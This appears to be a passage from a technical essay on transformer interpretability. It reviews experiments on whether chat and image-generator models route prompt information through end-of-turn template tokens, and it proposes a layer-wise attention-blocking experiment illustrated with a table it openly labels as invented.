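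In these experiments, only the earlier examples were hidden, and the model could always read the new question. The closest equivalent in a conversation is therefore an earlier turn rather than the user's latest message. It may make sense for a model to reduce four old examples to a general idea of the task while still reading the current question word by word.

Bai and colleagues also tested why the template wording is effective. Replacing it with random strings reduced Llama 7B's average from 74.8 to 15.5 per cent, but Llama 33B's only from 81.6 to 68.2. Using a different random string each time, instead of repeating the same ones, reduced Llama 13B's accuracy from 49 to 24 per cent. An end-of-turn token has no ordinary meaning, but it recurs throughout a conversation. If repetition helps a token gather information, the end-of-turn token may be more useful after several turns than after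 one.

### The layer after which the words stop mattering

The few-shot study stopped tokens in the new question from attending to certain earlier tokens, but it did not show at which layers they normally do so. Ben Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, had studied this in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B, which have 32 layers each. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?" and replaced the activation at "Italy" with the one at "France" from another prompt, from a chosen layer onward.

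The models answered "Paris" when the swap was made in an early layer, but still answered "Rome" when it was made in roughly the top third of the layers, from about layer 21. By then, the relevant information had already moved from "Italy" to later tokens, so changing that position had no effect.

The swap doesn't show how the information reached the last prompt token. It might have come directly from "Italy" or through the question mark.

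In other runs, the researchers changed the activations of all the earlier tokens, including any that might have held a summary. They either replaced the activations with random vectors of the same length or "froze" them, so that later layers kept using the activations from the chosen layer. On the capital-city questions, random vectors did no harm in about the top 30 per cent of layers, and freezing did no harm in about the top half. If the models used a summary on this task, it must have been ready by about the middle layers, and its information must have reached the token producing the answer before the last third.

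The cut-off was less clear on other tasks. For simple arithmetic with Llemma 7B, a model trained for mathematics, random vectors were harmless only in about the top tenth of the layers. When Mistral answered questions about a passage, even freezing lowered its accuracy unless it began in the last two or three layers. Random vectors also made Llama 2's and Mistral's summaries of news articles substantially worse. The "top third" cut-off is therefore not general. It was found with questions about capital cities, whose short answers depend on one word, whereas a summary has to draw on many parts of a text.

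#### What later work adds

These are older models, and the experiments tested neither template tokens nor the effect of chat fine-tuning. *Lend Me Your Eyes* examined Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 models, and compared four of the chat models with their base versions. Each prompt gave a text followed by a question about it. For example, the question might ask what a customer feels or what the customer needs. The paper measured how much the last prompt token's attention to the text changed with the question:

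$$
D=\frac12\sum_j\left|w_j(q_1)-w_j(q_2)\right|
$$

Here *w* is the share of that attention on token *j* of the text, and *q* is the question. A value of 0 means the model attends to the same words for both questions, and 1 means it attends to entirely different words.

In every chat model, the value was near zero in the early layers, rose between 40 and 70 per cent of the way through (about layers 13 to 22 in a 32-layer model), and fell again at the end. This fits the capital-city results, in which swapping a word had no effect in later layers.

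Attention changed much less in the base models. Chat fine-tuning seems to have made the last prompt token better at attending directly to the relevant words in the text. This is a reason to doubt that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to rely on a stored summary, although a model could learn to do both.

The measure shows only how attention is divided among the words of the text, not how much goes to the markers. The researchers also didn't block any of this attention in the chat models, so the replies might not depend on it.

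### Template tokens inside an image generator

Some image generators allow a rare test of the end-of-turn token because they encode the prompt with a chat-formatted language model. In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) mainly studied the Qwen-Image family. In these generators, Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that can also process images, receives the user's description in ChatML format. A separate transformer then uses Qwen2.5-VL's final-layer activations to turn random noise into a picture over a series of steps.

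The generator receives activations for the words of the description and for the five template tokens after them, from im_end to the line break after "assistant". It also has tokens for different parts of the picture. The text and image tokens can attend to each other, so a template token can get information from the unfinished picture, whereas an end-of-turn token in a chat model can't get information from the reply.

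#### What leaves the language model

Li and colleagues first tested whether the template tokens carried information about the description when they left the language model:

1. They kept the word activations for one description but used the template activations from another. The picture still showed what the words described.
2. They averaged the template activations over 100 descriptions and used that average for 40 new ones. The median similarity between the new pictures and the normal ones was 0.99, where 1 means identical according to a separate vision model. The mean was 0.93.

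The mean is lower because a few pictures changed greatly, showing a different object or the wrong number of objects. Strengthening the text's influence on the picture largely corrected these errors. The template tokens therefore carried a little information about the description, but the generator usually did not need it.

The averaging test supplies the control that the Gemma 2 swap lacked. It removed what was specific to one prompt, and this usually made little difference.

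This doesn't rule out a summary in the language model's middle layers, which the tokens of a chat reply could attend to. The image generator receives only the final layer's output, where a summary may no longer be useful to the language model.

#### What happens inside the generator

The template tokens carried little information when they arrived, but the image tokens attended to them strongly. For 553 short descriptions, averaging about eight words or word pieces, 76 per cent of the image tokens' attention to text went to the five template tokens. The im_end token received more attention than any other text token in 54 per cent of the measured combinations of step, layer and attention head. With descriptions ten times as long, the template tokens' share fell to 29 per cent, but each one still received about seven times as much attention as the average word.

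To find out what these tokens were doing, the researchers compared "An apple" with "A banana" in a faster version of the generator, limited to a single step:

1. They ran both descriptions and copied the queries, keys and values of selected attention heads from the banana run into the apple run.
2. They began with the heads in which image tokens attended most to the words of the description. This didn't produce a banana. The picture drifted towards a portrait of a person, which is what the generator produces when it has no description.
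3. They then reversed the order and began with the heads that attended least to the words. The apple became a banana after they had replaced about 18 per cent of the 1,440 heads.
4. In separate runs of the apple description, they blocked the template tokens from reading the words, in the first layer, then the first two, and so on. The apple survived.
5. They blocked the template tokens from reading the image tokens in the same way. Blocking the first layer had little effect, but the apple disappeared once the block covered the first two.

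Li and colleagues conclude that the object's identity passes from the words to the image tokens in the first layer, and from the image tokens to the template tokens in the second. Later layers can then read it from the template tokens, which the researchers call "implicit semantic registers".

#### How much the template tokens hold

Another of the paper's experiments suggests that the template tokens don't hold the identity alone. The researchers copied the queries, keys and values of every template token from the banana run into the apple run, without changing the image tokens. This disrupted the apple when only a fraction of the layers had been changed, but it never produced a banana. Copying the words' queries, keys and values instead had almost no effect until nearly all the layers had been changed, and it didn't produce a banana either. The researchers accept that the words and, especially,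 the image tokens hold part of the identity.

The successful transplant of attention heads included the image tokens, so it could have moved the banana through them. Blocking the template tokens from attending to the picture made the apple disappear, but this may have happened because these tokens receive so much attention that any abnormal activation there could disturb the whole picture. A transplant that turned the apple into a banana by changing only the template tokens would be much stronger evidence that they hold the object's identity.

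The role of im_end also varies between generators. In Krea-2-Turbo, which uses the same text format, the line break after "assistant" usually received the most attention. In FLUX.2, attention was spread over the system message, and the word "that" was most often the token with the most attention.

#### Why importance downstream is not evidence of a summary

The averaging test shows that the generator can usually make the right object even when the template tokens carry no information specific to the description when they reach it. Whatever those tokens hold in the generator's later layers must therefore come largely from the generator's own computation. A researcher who looked only at the later layers would naturally infer instead that the language model had stored "apple" in the template tokens, because the im_end token attracts a great deal of attention there and interfering with the template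 tokens destroys the apple.

The same mistake is possible within a chat model. Patching the word "assistant" in a late layer can change a reply even if the information reached it directly from the user's words rather than through the end-of-turn token.

Strong attention to the end-of-turn token is only weak evidence that the token stores a summary of the prompt, because it may be an "attention sink", a token that attracts a lot of attention despite having little content. The first token in Llama 2's prompts is an example.

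### Blocking a chat reply layer by layer

These studies suggest an experiment that hides the content tokens of the user's latest message from the reply, as Bai and colleagues hid the content of their examples, and varies the layers at which the block applies. Hiding the end-of-turn token in separate runs would show what that token contributes.

The researchers could use the French and German prompts from the invented Apollo 11 example and measure how much of the difference between them survives at the word after the fixed opening. The experiment has four sets of runs:

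1. The reply has full access to the prompt.
2. The reply tokens can't read the content tokens from layer *k* upwards. The researchers repeat this for every value of *k*.
3. The reply tokens can read the content tokens but not the end-of-turn token from layer *k* upwards.
4. The reply tokens can read neither from layer *k* upwards.

The markers can still attend to the content tokens throughout. The results below are invented and show the share of the language difference that survives in a 32-layer model.

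| First blocked layer | Content tokens blocked | End-of-turn token blocked | Both blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 21 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In the top row, the block covers every layer. The reply keeps 95 per cent of the difference when only the end-of-turn token is hidden, so it doesn't depend on that token. But when the content tokens are hidden, also hiding the end-of-turn token reduces the share from 75 to 40 per cent, so the token can then supply a good part of the information. The remaining 40 per cent must come from the markers after it.

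The lower rows show at which layers the reply reads this information. With the content tokens hidden, the end-of-turn token contributes 0.35 when the block starts at layer 1, 0.25 at layer 11, 0.10 at layer 16 and almost nothing at layer 21. In this example, the reply therefore does most of this reading before layer 21. Researchers could also block layers 1 to *k* instead, to see whether the reply can recover by reading the same tokens in later layers. The attention results from *Lend Me Your Eyes* suggest testing the layers between 40 and 70 per cent of the model's depth most closely.

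The markers after the end-of-turn token complicate the comparison, because they may have copied the language from that token or from the user's content tokens. Blocking the markers from reading the end-of-turn token would remove any copy that came through it. Blocking them from reading the content tokens instead would leave the reply with only one indirect route to the message, and would show how much the markers can still get from the end-of-turn token.

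If the end-of-turn token is an attention sink, hiding it would redirect much of the attention and could damage the reply. The averaging test from the image study can check for this effect. The researchers would keep the content tokens hidden but leave the end-of-turn token readable. Before the later markers read it, they would replace its activations in every layer with their average over many prompts, half requesting each language. If the language difference fell about as far as it did when they blocked all access to the token, the loss would come from missing information about the prompt, not from redirected attention.
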